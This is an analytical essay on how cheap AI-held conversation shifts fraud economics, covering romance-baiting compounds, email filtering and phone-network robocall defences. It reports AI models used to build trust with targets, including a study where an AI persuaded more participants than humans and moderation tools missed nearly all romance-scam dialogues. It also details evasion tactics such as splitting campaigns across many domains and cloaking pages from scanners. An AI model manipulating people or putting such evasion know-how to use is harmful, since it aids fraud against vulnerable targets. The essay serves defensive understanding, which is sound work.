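Herley supports the explanation with his model and the count of scam emails. The explanation accounts for a choice that otherwise looks foolish, but it remains untested because he did not compare the replies to different openings or ask fraudsters why they chose theirs.

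### When a machine holds the conversation

If an AI holds each conversation for $1, the plausible email in the example earns $39,000 and the implausible one just under $20,000. The plausible email earns more whenever a conversation costs less than about $21. The fraudster can then afford to talk to people who will probably recognize the fraud, so he no longer has a reason to deter them from replying.

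The table uses Herley's formulas to estimate how far this could go. It again assumes a million people, 100 of them viable, and a gain of $20,000 from each viable person. The attacker ranks people by how promising they look, and his ranking puts a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. The 20 cents in the last row is an assumed cost for an automated conversation.

| Attacker's situation | How much more common the weakest acceptable score is among viable people | Non-viable people approached | Victims found, out of 100 |
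|---|---|---|---|
| A failure costs $20, and he needs a victim for every 20 failures | 500 times | 7 | 0.6 |
| A failure costs $20, and he can wait for profits | 10 times | 15,000 | 36 |
| A failure costs 20 cents | 0.1 times | 640,000 | 99 |

When a conversation costs 20 cents, the attacker approaches even people who look less promising than average, and he finds nearly all the victims. The first two rows differ only in how long he can afford to go without a success, so cheap conversations help him partly because a run of failures no longer ruins him, with a thousand failures costing $200.

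In *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, Herley argues that an attacker needs either costs that scale or an efficient way of finding viable targets. Cheap conversation gives attackers costs that scale, so finding targets efficiently matters less. It also weakens Herley's proposed defence of giving fraudsters decoys, plausible people to talk to who would never pay. In one of his examples, a tenfold fall in the share of viable people cuts the number of victims 3,500-fold, because the attacker can no longer afford to look for them. An attacker whose conversations cost 20 cents each would lose much less to decoys.

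The calculation leaves out any penalty for being noticed. The attacker in the last row contacts 640,000 people who won't pay him, and any of them can report him.

### What happens in romance-baiting operations

Romance-baiting is a good test of this reasoning because the conversations last for weeks and fill most of the working day. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, held between 2022 and 2025. Low-level workers made up 115 of them, mostly trafficking survivors, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities and survivor networks, so they are not a random sample of the industry.

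The compounds select their targets much as Herley would expect. Workers first contact large numbers of people and ask about their age, job, family and investment experience. Managers then decide who is worth pursuing and drop people who have little money, answer rarely or keep expressing doubts. Other workers spend weeks or months building trust before passing the target to a senior specialist who extracts the money. In a Myanmar division of about 300 people that the researchers mapped, 87% of staff worked on first contact and trust-building. Almost all of that work is typing from scripts, which a language model could do.

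All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 into 2025 said that workers there used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, improve their wording and draft replies. Fewer than 35% described attempts to go further, such as having one worker use AI to answer several targets at once. None reported an operation that had fully automated the weeks of trust-building.

Insiders gave cost as the main reason, saying trafficked workers were still cheaper than model access. It is therefore less safe to assume that AI conversation costs almost nothing for long frauds than for single emails. Suppose a romance scam takes 1,000 AI replies at one cent each, or $10 in total. If a coerced worker costs his captors $10 a day and handles 30 conversations over a month, each conversation also costs $10. The interviews give no prices, so these amounts are assumptions, but they show how the insiders could be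 right. AI has probably become relatively cheaper since then, as model prices have been falling and police raids make compounds more expensive to run.

The last stage, extracting the money, is harder to automate. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic hand-offs between workers, and managers reserve this stage for their most skilled people because a mistake there wastes weeks of work. Even if AI handles the earlier conversation, a target who trusts it for a month and then refuses to pay still takes up a specialist's time. If AI brought ten times as many trusting targets to the same number of specialists, the specialists would again have to choose between them, and Herley's problem would return at the point of payment for this kind of fraud.

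In the study's experiment, 46% of participants did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked, which supports the claim that an AI can do the middle stage. The conversations lasted seven days, participants sent most of their messages to the AI, and the final request was to install a harmless app. The AI recommended a productivity app, which it had mentioned two days earlier in a story about helping a friend, while the human recommended a puzzle app, so the partner was not the only difference between the two requests. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, and the researchers expect real scammers to do better.

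The experiment can't show how many conversations an AI would waste. Participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas most people never answer a stranger's message or soon stop replying. Installing an app is also a much smaller commitment than sending someone your savings. The result makes it likely that an AI can replace the worker who builds trust, but we can infer little from it about how many less credulous people would go on to pay.

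Companies that sell access to models could make automation more expensive by refusing to serve scammers, but the filters in the study did not help. The researchers generated 250 romance-baiting dialogues and checked them with moderation tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. Meta's tool flagged 97.6% of comparable tax-scam dialogues but only 2% of the romance-baiting ones, and even those flags were for harmless messages. Friendly conversation contains nothing for such a filter to flag. The test did not cover what a company might notice from an account's overall activity, such as hundreds of romantic conversations running at once.

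### Costs that remain when text is cheap

A tailored email costs about three cents to write and one cent to send, so making the writing free would cut the total by only three quarters. If filters reacted after ten emails from a domain instead of 100, sending would cost ten cents per email, more than three times as much as writing.

Attackers can save money by reusing names, domains and accounts, but reuse makes a campaign easier to recognise. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have caught their campaign by its invented senders' names. New identities can be expensive. In romance-baiting, identity documents for a new profile often cost $70 to $100, far more than the text of any message.

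Some infrastructure is cheap because scammers can use it on many victims. One trafficking survivor said that a copy of a fake investment site, with its source code, cost a little over $200. That is trivial if the site stays up for months, but scammers have to pay it again each time someone gets the site taken down.

Cashing out also takes work for each victim. Herley points out that criminals may steal millions of passwords but still have to recruit and manage money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. At the Braunschweig click rate and the middle conversion rate, a million delivered emails would lead to about 2,400 payments of $136. The attacker would need enough accounts to receive them and would have to move the money before the banks froze it.

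## How email systems detect a mass campaign

Delivering a million emails is much harder than writing them. Before an email reaches an inbox, the receiving system can check which server sent it, whether the sender's domain is genuine, how much mail that sender produces, which other emails the text resembles and where the links lead. It can also remove the email after delivery. All of these measures can work against a campaign as a whole, and wording every email differently mainly makes it harder to compare texts.

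### Which server sent the email

Email systems can identify a spam sender by its IP address, however its emails are worded. A computer that delivers an email reveals this address, the number that identifies it on the internet, before it transmits any text. Email providers rate each address by the mail it has sent to all their users. Blocklist operators publish the addresses of known spam senders, and any provider can refuse mail from them. Some operators find these senders with spamtraps, mailboxes that nobody uses and so should get no legitimate mail.

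*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured what such defences did to some very large campaigns. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers, that sent spam for its operators. They ran eight of the intermediaries that passed instructions to the infected computers, and replaced the links in those instructions so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' site.

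Researchers followed three campaigns in March and April 2008. One advertised an online pharmacy. The other two used social engineering, in which the email promised an electronic postcard or joke from a friend and the site offered a program for viewing it. In the original campaigns, that program was Storm's own malware.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
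| Emails accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Final step | 28 attempted purchases | 316 ran the program | 225 ran the program |

About three quarters of the emails failed at the first stage, because the address was invalid or the mail server refused them. The pharmacy campaign sent about 33,000 emails for each visit and 12.4 million for each attempted purchase.

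An email that a server accepts can still end up in the spam folder. Kanich and colleagues measured this by adding test accounts to Storm's mailing lists and counting the emails that reached the accounts' inboxes. The table gives that count per million emails sent to the accounts.

| Filter | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 68 | 18 | 23 |
| Yahoo | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Hotmail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
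| Barracuda (a commercial filter, set slightly looser than usual) | 1,310 | not tested | 83 |

These rates are too low to account for the visits. The postcard campaign got 46 visits per million emails, more than twice the number that reached Gmail inboxes and about eight times the number that reached Yahoo's. The April Fool campaign got 68 visits per million, more than any of the three large providers let through. Some people may have clicked on links in their spam folders, but most of the visitors probably used email services with weaker filters. Kanich and colleagues found many small domains that seemed to have no effective protection. Few of these domains received much of the spam, but together they made up a significant share of the targets.

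Of 40,864 infected computers that reported on their email deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blocklist during the two weeks of monitoring. Most of these were listed before the researchers first saw them receive instructions, typically more than four days before. For those listed afterward, the median delay was an hour and a half.

After a computer appeared on the blocklist, its delivery rate fell at most of the 10,879 domains examined. At some it fell almost to zero, while at others it didn't change, presumably because they didn't use such a list. The blocklist may not explain the whole drop, since filters could also have learned to recognise the emails while the computer kept sending.

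Storm's operators had already tried to defeat text filters by making every email different. Each infected computer filled in templates from lists of words and random strings. This method was much cruder than a language model, but better writing would not have removed any of the computers from the blocklist.

Tailoring each email would also have been far too expensive. The 28 purchases were worth about $2,700 in all. At the going rate of just under $80 per million emails, a hired spammer would have charged more than $25,000 to send the pharmacy emails, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy for themselves. Tailoring at three cents per email would have added more than $10 million, about 375 times the cost of sending. In the earlier estimate, tailoring broke even at a 12% delivery rate, which is well over a thousand times the share of Storm's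 pharmacy emails that reached Gmail inboxes.

Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. Nobody who paid for tailored text would send it the way the Storm botnet did, where each infected computer had an average of about 11,000 pharmacy emails to send. A more careful attacker would send far fewer from each source and look like many small, unrelated senders.

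### Domain names and volume limits

Anyone can put a false sender's address on an email. Three technical standards help the receiving server detect this:

- SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server verifies with a key published by the owner of the signing domain.
- DMARC requires one of these checks to succeed for the domain that the recipient sees in the "From" line. It also lets the owner ask other providers to reject or quarantine emails that fail.

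Each check covers one email, and rewording the email doesn't change the result. The standards help providers pool evidence across emails because they tie each email to a domain that the attacker can't easily forge. A provider can then judge the domain by all the email sent from it to any recipient, even if the domain moves to a new server. Domain owners can also ask providers for summaries of which emails passed or failed, which may reveal that someone is impersonating them.

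However, an attacker can register a domain, publish the right records and pass all three checks. The Braunschweig researchers gave their invented senders matching domains, such as one for an academic conference. Authentication would stop an outsider from using the university's domain, but it doesn't verify that a conference exists.

Providers also count how many emails each sender sends. An ordinary Gmail account can send to about 500 recipients a day, so sending a million emails in one day would take about 2,000 accounts. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three authentication standards, make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing emails, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends 5,000 or more emails a day to personal Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer email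 service in 2025.

These rules make it harder to send bulk mail in someone else's name, but they do much less against an attacker with many domains. If he sends about 100 emails from each domain, as in the earlier cost estimate, he needs 10,000 domains to send a million emails, but none of them comes near Google's threshold.

The attacker's success depends on whether those 10,000 domains look unrelated. Suppose a provider blocks a group of related emails once m of them have arrived, and that it can divide the campaign into g groups. The campaign then gets at most

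delivered emails = g × m

If at most m = 100 emails from each group can get through, all million emails can arrive when every domain forms its own group, but only 100 can when the provider recognises the domains as one campaign. With a single group, the delivery rate falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of emails sent, so sending more gains the attacker nothing. To keep the rate constant, the attacker has to increase the number of separate groups in proportion to the number of emails.

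### How similar the emails are

Providers can link senders that look unrelated by comparing the emails they send. Changing a word is enough to evade a filter that looks for exact copies. A similarity hash is harder to evade because it reduces each text to a short code, and similar texts get similar codes. The filter can then group emails from different servers and domains, and a verdict against one email can count against the rest of its group.

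Attackers have responded by varying their emails. Gmail was blocking more than 100 million phishing emails a day in 2019, and 68% of them were new variations, according to Bursztein and Oliveira (2019), in *Understanding why phishing attacks are so effective and how to mitigate them*. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, said in a talk that most of the changes were small. According to *#BHUSA*, Infosecurity Magazine's report on that talk, a bulk campaign lasted 13 hours, while a "boutique" campaign, which attackers craft for particular people within organisations, lasted about seven minutes.

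Gmail blocked every email counted in the 68%, so it was able to recognise new variations. The figure doesn't measure how many others Gmail missed, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that filters can't keep up. The seven-minute duration is also ambiguous, since a campaign might end because the attackers have reached everyone on a short list or because Gmail has begun to block it.

*Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails sent to Gmail users over five months in 2020. It counted 406,002 phishing campaigns, of which 91% sent fewer than 1,000 emails and 99.9% sent fewer than 10,000. Although most campaigns were small, the largest tenth accounted for 76% of phishing emails.

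Half of the phishing campaigns lasted three days or less, and 80% lasted less than a week. Simoiu and colleagues think the attackers kept replacing their campaigns to avoid detection. (They measured duration in days, so a seven-minute campaign would count as one day.)

In that study, a campaign means a group of emails with similar similarity hashes. An operator who switches templates starts a new campaign by this definition, even when using the same servers to seek the same passwords. The 406,002 small campaigns could therefore belong to far fewer operators. The study also followed only campaigns that reached at least 50 people in a week, so a million individually written emails might not show up as a campaign.

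AI makes it easy to produce emails that a similarity hash would not group together. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues compared emails that a model had written to the same person, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged between 0.20 and 0.23. At that level, two emails with 100 distinct words each would share about 36, many of them probably everyday words. Emails to different people would presumably share even fewer.

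Exact copies are already a minority of phishing emails. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) began with 3.8 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, supplied by an industry group. Removing duplicates and incomplete emails left 2.9 million, so at most 24% were duplicates. The remaining emails may still have been similar, because two emails that differ by one word are not exact copies.

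AI has also become common in ordinary spam. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) worked with Barracuda, which sells the filter in the Storm experiment, to study emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They used programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers could use those emails to measure how often the programs wrongly labeled human writing as AI.

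By April 2025, AI had written 51% of the spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee for a payment. AI was therefore much less common in the kind of fraud that relies most on tailoring, though these figures are 18 months old.

Most of the attackers seem to have used AI for modest purposes. Their AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than those written by people, but they were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of one another, and Barracuda suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and attracted more clicks.

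Wei Hao, the lead author, told Columbia Engineering that better writing makes spam harder to detect. That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because its sample contained only emails that Barracuda had detected. If AI-written spam escapes detection more often than other spam, its true share is higher than 51%. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that Asaf Cidon, a co-author of the study, saw little reason to worry as long as AI-written spam remains text-based.

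### Links, hosting and removal after delivery

Most phishing emails link to a web page, which email providers can open and check automatically. If the page is malicious, they can block its address for everyone, and browsers can warn people who click. Bursztein and Oliveira report that Google's list of dangerous sites protects more than four billion devices. An email to a Gmail user can therefore lead to a warning for someone who uses a different email service.

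Automatic checks of links in emails were already common in 2008. Kanich and colleagues gave each pharmacy email a unique link, which let them match visits to emails. Scanners and other automated visitors came from a tenth of the internet addresses that visited the links, but they opened more than half of the links that received any visit. Almost 30% of their visits came within 20 seconds of the email being sent.

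People were much slower. Only about 10% of human visitors clicked immediately. Most clicked within a day, but another 10% took between a week and a month. An attacker can send a small campaign in seven minutes, but the page has to stay up until people click. If a provider identifies the page after an hour, it can still protect everyone who hasn't yet clicked.

Filters can match a link even when each email is worded differently, so attackers vary the links as well. Cofense, a company that sells phishing defences, found that 76% of the initial links in malicious emails in 2025 appeared only once among all its customers, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale*. A list of known bad links would not have matched them. But 94% of these unique links led to infrastructure that Cofense had seen before. On those figures, fewer than 5% of all the initial links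 were unique and led to infrastructure new to Cofense.

Shared infrastructure helps defenders only if they can block it. A server that hosts only phishing pages is easy to block, but blocking a popular cloud service would also cut off many legitimate sites. Help Net Security doesn't report how much of the 94% involved each kind. The research covered emails in companies' inboxes, so many had presumably got past at least one filter even though their infrastructure was familiar.

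Attackers also try to mislead automatic scanners with phishing pages that collect details such as the visitor's browser plugins, screen size and location. If a page detects analysis tools, it redirects the visitor or displays an error message, leaving the scanner no malicious page to examine. However, showing different content to different visitors can itself look suspicious.

Attackers who buy phishing as a service may be easier to link to one another. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) describes a service that personalises each message for its victim and sells subscriptions for $600 to $1,500. If its customers share servers or page designs, detecting one customer's attack could expose the others. The reported growth of 1,380% is hard to assess because SC Media was summarising a news report on research by the security firm Huntress.

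Some malicious emails have no link to check. In Cofense's data, 18% of malicious emails were conversational and asked the recipient to reply or carry out some routine task. The attacker still needs an address that can receive the replies, and providers can connect emails that share one. If he uses a different address for each target, providers have very little to connect the emails by until the conversation turns to money.

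Providers can move or delete emails already in people's mailboxes when new evidence, such as a newly identified phishing page or a recipient's report, arrives after delivery. Microsoft does this automatically for organisations that use its email service. A system that searches for a shared domain or link can find a campaign's emails even if they are worded differently. Removal doesn't help someone who has already typed a password into the phishing page, so it limits the harm from a campaign without making the first emails less likely to succeed.

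### Why one filter missed almost every tailored email

The Braunschweig experiment looks like strong evidence against email filters. Its 10% click rate came from emails that the university had let past its filter, but Czybik and colleagues also report that the university's commercial spam filter and a second security system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when exposed to them.

Even allowing for chance, this result means the systems would have flagged no more than about 0.15% of such emails. The text contained almost nothing that would trigger them. Conference invitations are ordinary mail at a university, and a filter that blocked everything resembling one would also block many legitimate ones.

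The emails also had the advantage of coming from the server of a commercial training platform, which presumably had no record of sending real spam. The university had run phishing exercises before, so its systems may have adapted to such mail. Czybik and colleagues don't say in their discussion whether the systems assessed the server and domains or only the content. A criminal with a newly registered domain might do worse.

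Still, the result probably does reflect how a filter at a single organisation would treat the first few emails of a tailored campaign. If nobody has identified the campaign yet, the filter has no bad reputation to use. A provider could recognise later emails by the invented senders' names, as Czybik and colleagues note, or by the links. Each link ended in its own random string of 22 characters, but all the emails from one sender used the same domain. Cofense's data has the same pattern of unique links on shared infrastructure.

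The two findings are compatible. Tailored text gets an email past a filter that checks each email separately, and shared infrastructure exposes the rest of the campaign once somebody has identified one of its emails. In terms of the earlier formula, the Braunschweig attacker had thousands of different texts but only a handful of groups. If a provider had recognised each sender after 100 emails, only a few hundred of the 3,949 would have arrived.

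An attacker could probably afford more senders and domains. Reaching a million people in groups of 50 would take 20,000 groups, and buying one domain for each group at a dollar apiece would add two cents to each email, less than the cost of writing it. It is harder to ensure that the groups share nothing else, such as their hosting, the code of their pages or the time at which their domains appeared. Storm managed to vary its text but not its reputation, and Cofense's 94% suggests that most attackers in 2025 still reused infrastructure. Separating it may have been too difficult, or reuse may have worked well enough.

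### What providers' block rates can show

Google claims much better results than the Braunschweig filter achieved. Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to *New research reveals who's targeted by email attacks* (Kumaran and Thomas, 2021). Both results could be accurate, because almost none of the mail counted in the 99.9% resembles a tailored email.

Suppose a provider receives a million crude spam emails and stops all but 100. It also receives 1,000 tailored phishing emails and stops half of them. It has missed 600 emails out of 1,001,000, so its block rate is 99.94%, even though half of the tailored emails got through. If spammers then send twice as much crude spam and the filter stops the same share of each kind, the block rate rises to 99.97%.

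The provider also has to know what it missed. In the example, if nobody recognises the 500 tailored emails that arrived, the provider counts only 100 misses and reports 99.99%. People are least likely to recognise the most convincing emails, so the misses that matter most are the most likely to go uncounted. Simoiu and colleagues say their own figures are too low for similar reasons. They counted an email as phishing only if it contained a link on Google's list of dangerous sites, which leaves out conversational fraud and pages that Google never identified.

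Even the number of blocked emails depends heavily on definitions. In 2019, Google reported blocking more than 100 million phishing emails a day. Simoiu and colleagues found 532 million over 147 days in 2020, or about 3.6 million a day. Their study covered only consumer accounts and used that narrower definition, which may explain much of the gap. Since two counts from the same company can differ by a factor of almost 30, a year-to-year change in such figures may reflect a change in what the company counts.

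Providers' data are still good evidence about the attacks they detect, including their size and how quickly they change. Measuring the delivery rate requires sending a known number of emails to test accounts and counting how many arrive. Kanich and colleagues did this for crude spam at enormous volume. The Braunschweig filter test comes closest for tailored emails, but it involved one organisation and fewer than 4,000 emails, far too few to show how the delivery rate would change at a million.

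## How phone networks filter mass calling

A phone company has to decide whether to connect a call before the caller has spoken, whereas an email provider can inspect a message before delivering it and remove it later. The phone company has a few seconds to decide and can use only the displayed number, the call's route and its timing. By the time there is any speech to inspect, the deception may have begun.

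The displayed number is weak evidence of who is calling, because the phone network's older protocols carry whatever number the caller claims without checking it. Displaying a false number is called spoofing. In *Robocalls*, Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) analysed 8.7 million calls to a honeypot of more than 100,000 phone numbers that had no real users and were kept to attract unwanted calls. The researchers work for Infobip, which sells communication services. In 90% of the calls, the displayed number was from the same country as the number called. Many of those callers had probably picked a domestic number to seem familiar.

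Robocalls are calls that a machine dials or that play a recorded or artificial voice, and many of them are legal. Schools use them to announce closures, and one town's call to the honeypot reminded residents about a hazardous waste collection day. Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, of which 2.13 billion were telemarketing or suspected scams, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). Those estimates come from YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app. A filter that blocked every automated call would also block reminders, notifications and similar calls, which make up about half of the total.

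### Caller authentication

The main American defence against spoofing is a set of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US phone regulator, has required most carriers to use them since June 2021. According to the FCC's proposed rules, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the carrier that puts a call on the network attaches the caller's number, a digital signature and one of three ratings, called attestation levels. The recipient's carrier checks the signature with a public key.

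- A means that the carrier knows its customer and vouches for the customer's right to use the number.
- B means that it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number.
- C means that it doesn't know the caller, for instance because the call came from another network.

A signature identifies the carrier that vouches for a call, much as DKIM identifies the domain that signed an email, but it doesn't show that the caller is honest. The FCC (2025) acknowledged in an earlier notice that authentication often doesn't tell people who is calling.

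Robocallers soon got their calls signed. Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024), in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, studied about three million recorded calls to two American honeypots, the older of which had run since 2019. About 60% of calls to the older honeypot were signed in November 2021, and about 80% were in May 2024. In 2024, 51% of the calls to it had an A rating. Robocallers don't need to spoof numbers if they have real ones from a carrier that will vouch for them.

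The ratings are still somewhat informative. TransNexus, which sells robocall-prevention software, collects data from hundreds of carriers. The table gives the figures in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

| Rating | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A C-rated call was about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-rated one, but A-rated calls are so common that they still made up about 39% of signed robocalls. Blocking every C-rated call would stop 45% of signed robocalls, but it would also block about 12 other calls for each robocall stopped. Ratings are therefore more useful as one clue among several than as the sole reason to block a call. They are least reliable for the carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls. At the top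 ten of these carriers, 71% of signed calls had an A rating.

Only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, though this was the highest share TransNexus has recorded. Signatures travel only over internet-based networks, so a call loses its signature if any carrier on the route uses older equipment. TNS, another vendor, found that 85% of calls between the largest US carriers had signatures in 2025, but only 17.5% of those between smaller carriers did, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*. The honeypot calls of 2024 had signatures more often than ordinary calls do now, but this may be because of the networks that served the honeypots.

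Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that STIR/SHAKEN has not been effective. According to Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025), the FCC's first evaluation, in 2022, considered only whether STIR/SHAKEN could authenticate numbers, not whether it reduced illegal calls. Its signatures do help investigators, because they identify a carrier to start from.

### Labelling and blocking numbers

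Carriers and call-blocking apps also track the calls and complaints associated with each number. If someone uses a number to make thousands of short calls, or many people complain about it, they can block it or display a warning such as "Scam Likely". Pandit (2020), in *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype*, considered lists of flagged numbers fairly ineffective because callers can spoof a new number.

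Prasad and colleagues estimated the largest share of calls a blocklist could stop, assuming it adds each number after that number's first call and blocks every later one. A list built from a honeypot's own calls would have stopped 43% of further calls to the older honeypot and 55% of those to the newer one. Either honeypot's list would have stopped only 10% to 16% of calls to the other. A list built from consumer complaints would have stopped 12% to 21%, and fewer in practice, because people usually complained about a number after a honeypot had already recorded it. A large carrier handles far more calls than a honeypot receives, so its list should do better.

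The number of emails that got through depended on how many unrelated groups a provider saw. On the phone, each displayed number can look like a separate group, and callers can spoof new numbers for free. The honeypot in the Infobip study received a median of six calls from each calling number over about nine months. The busiest 1% of numbers accounted for 24% of the calls, so they are worth blocking, but the least busy 90% accounted for 46%.

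Defenders can catch more calls by linking different numbers to one campaign. Prasad and colleagues grouped recordings by sound, using a speech model to convert each one into 768 values and matching those with similar values. At the older honeypot, 360,723 recordings fell into 43,822 groups, the largest with more than 3,000 calls. Each group is a single recorded message, so an operator with ten scripts would appear as ten groups. A blocklist of numbers that had called the older honeypot would have caught 10% of calls to the newer one, whereas 18% of the newer one's grouped calls used a message that also appeared at the older one.

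Grouping calls by sound requires someone to answer, so a carrier can't use it to decide whether to connect a new call. Altwlkany and colleagues tried grouping by timing alone. They linked two numbers if both had called the same honeypot line within 24 hours, and checked whether linked callers delivered similar messages. Transcripts from US calls had an average similarity of 0.73 within a group and 0.52 between groups, where 1 means the same content. The difference is too large to be chance, but the check covered only 1,459 of roughly 202,000 numbers, because few calls had a usable transcript. If the result holds up more widely, carriers could recognise a campaign without access to the audio.

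### Tracing calls and removing carriers

A caller whose number is blocked can switch to another, so investigators try to find the carrier that let the caller onto the network. More than 1,000 companies carry calls in North America, and each knows only which company handed it a given call. Investigators therefore start with the recipient's carrier and work backwards one company at a time. In the US, the Industry Traceback Group coordinates these requests, and it handled more than 300 a month in 2024. The FCC requires carriers to answer each request within 24 hours, but a full trace can still take several days.

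Regulators can then act against the carrier. Every provider must describe its precautions in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and other carriers may accept calls only from providers listed there, so removal cuts a provider off from the US phone network. The FCC removed more than 1,200 providers in August 2025, mostly for deficient filings. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs who may sign calls, reports that FCC orders led it to remove and add many providers during 2025.

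The best evidence on enforcement comes from Project Point of No Entry, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, acted against companies that bring foreign calls into the country. Prasad and colleagues report that about 99% of the targeted campaigns stopped, but most campaigns don't last long anyway. At the older honeypot, 1,925 message groups matched recordings from the project, and eight of them (0.4%) were active in 2024. Of all 43,822 groups, only 1,621 (3.7%) were active that year, including some that had just begun. The targeted groups were about a ninth as likely to be active, so enforcement probably helped, but the 99% figure overstates its effect.

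Enforcement was also very slow. The honeypot had usually recorded a campaign before the first call that investigators traced, on average 387 days earlier, and enforcement came only after the trace. Half of the callback numbers in the honeypot's recorded messages were in use for less than a day. Operators also prepared for losing a carrier. One campaign, which threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes, used ten carriers.

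Twenty-five carriers accounted for 80% of illegal calls in an analysis by the telecoms firm ZipDX that the FCC cites. Investigators can therefore concentrate on a small share of the 10,872 providers that the database listed in April 2026. Part of the obstacle to stopping these calls is that carriers earn money from carrying them. Consumer advocates told the FCC that other companies kept accepting scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco even after repeated traces had led to it. In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to investigate the companies that send them calls and act on what they find.

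### Screening and refusing calls

Google's Pixel phones and recent iPhones can answer an unknown call, ask for the caller's name and reason, and show the reply before the owner picks up. Altwlkany and colleagues describe a research prototype that asked callers to identify themselves and detected mass robocalls with about 93% accuracy. Its successor, RoboHalt, held a conversation with the caller and reached 88.7%. Both tests predate good conversational AI, and an automated caller that can answer sensibly would presumably pass more often.

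Screening may also discourage callers. When the Infobip honeypot switched from rejecting calls to answering them with a recorded warning, the daily number of calls sometimes fell to a tenth of its previous level. The callers may have detected a machine and dropped those numbers, or they may have reacted to the warning that they were being recorded.

Most people screen calls from unknown numbers themselves, without software. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, only 19% of Americans said they generally answered their mobile phone when an unknown number called. Another 67% didn't answer but would check a voicemail, and 14% ignored the voicemail too. This habit works much like a countermeasure against mass calling as a whole, because people who get calls from one operator learn to ignore calls from the next.

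When people ignore calls from unknown numbers, they also miss calls from strangers with a legitimate reason to ring, such as a hospital or a delivery driver. Prasad's *Systems and Techniques to Characterize Robocalls* cites a news story about a lost hiker who ignored calls from rescuers. The response rate of Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, though robocalls are only one possible reason.

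When people stop answering their phones, this also gives any single robocall operator little reason to hold back, because the loss is spread over all callers. An operator who makes 1% of robocalls bears roughly 1% of the damage he does, whereas an email attacker whose campaign is blocked by a provider bears the loss himself. Since carriers don't charge for unanswered calls, the robocall operator can respond to a halved answer rate by dialling twice as many people.

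### What conversational AI voices change

An AI caller can change its wording and voice on every call, which defeats methods that group recordings by sound. Some callers held back their message even before AI made this easy. Prasad and colleagues describe a caller that asked for the business owner and hung up after six seconds of silence. Their interactive honeypot, which played prompts to keep callers talking, collected nearly ten times as many callback numbers in 2024 as their honeypot that only said hello. They expected generative AI to make such interactive calls more common.

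AI could also remove the need for a callback number. In the Infobip study, a third of the US robocalls with enough speech to analyse gave a number to call back, which has to be genuine for the scammer to receive the call. A scammer doesn't need one if an AI carries out the whole deception in the first conversation, as in the phone trial by Figueiredo and colleagues.

The operator still needs a carrier to place the calls. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Investigators traced the calls to Lingo Telecom, a carrier that had given them A ratings. The artificial voice didn't hinder the trace, but the FCC's order to stop came about two weeks after the calls, when the primary was over. That February, the FCC also ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under existing robocall law, so callers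 need the recipient's consent. The ruling gives regulators a clearer case against AI callers, though it won't deter fraudsters who are already breaking the law.

Suppose an operator wants a million AI conversations, one person in ten answers, and carriers block each number after 100 calls. He would have to make ten million calls from 100,000 phone numbers. Spoofed numbers are free, but he would have to rent or buy numbers that pass caller ID authentication.

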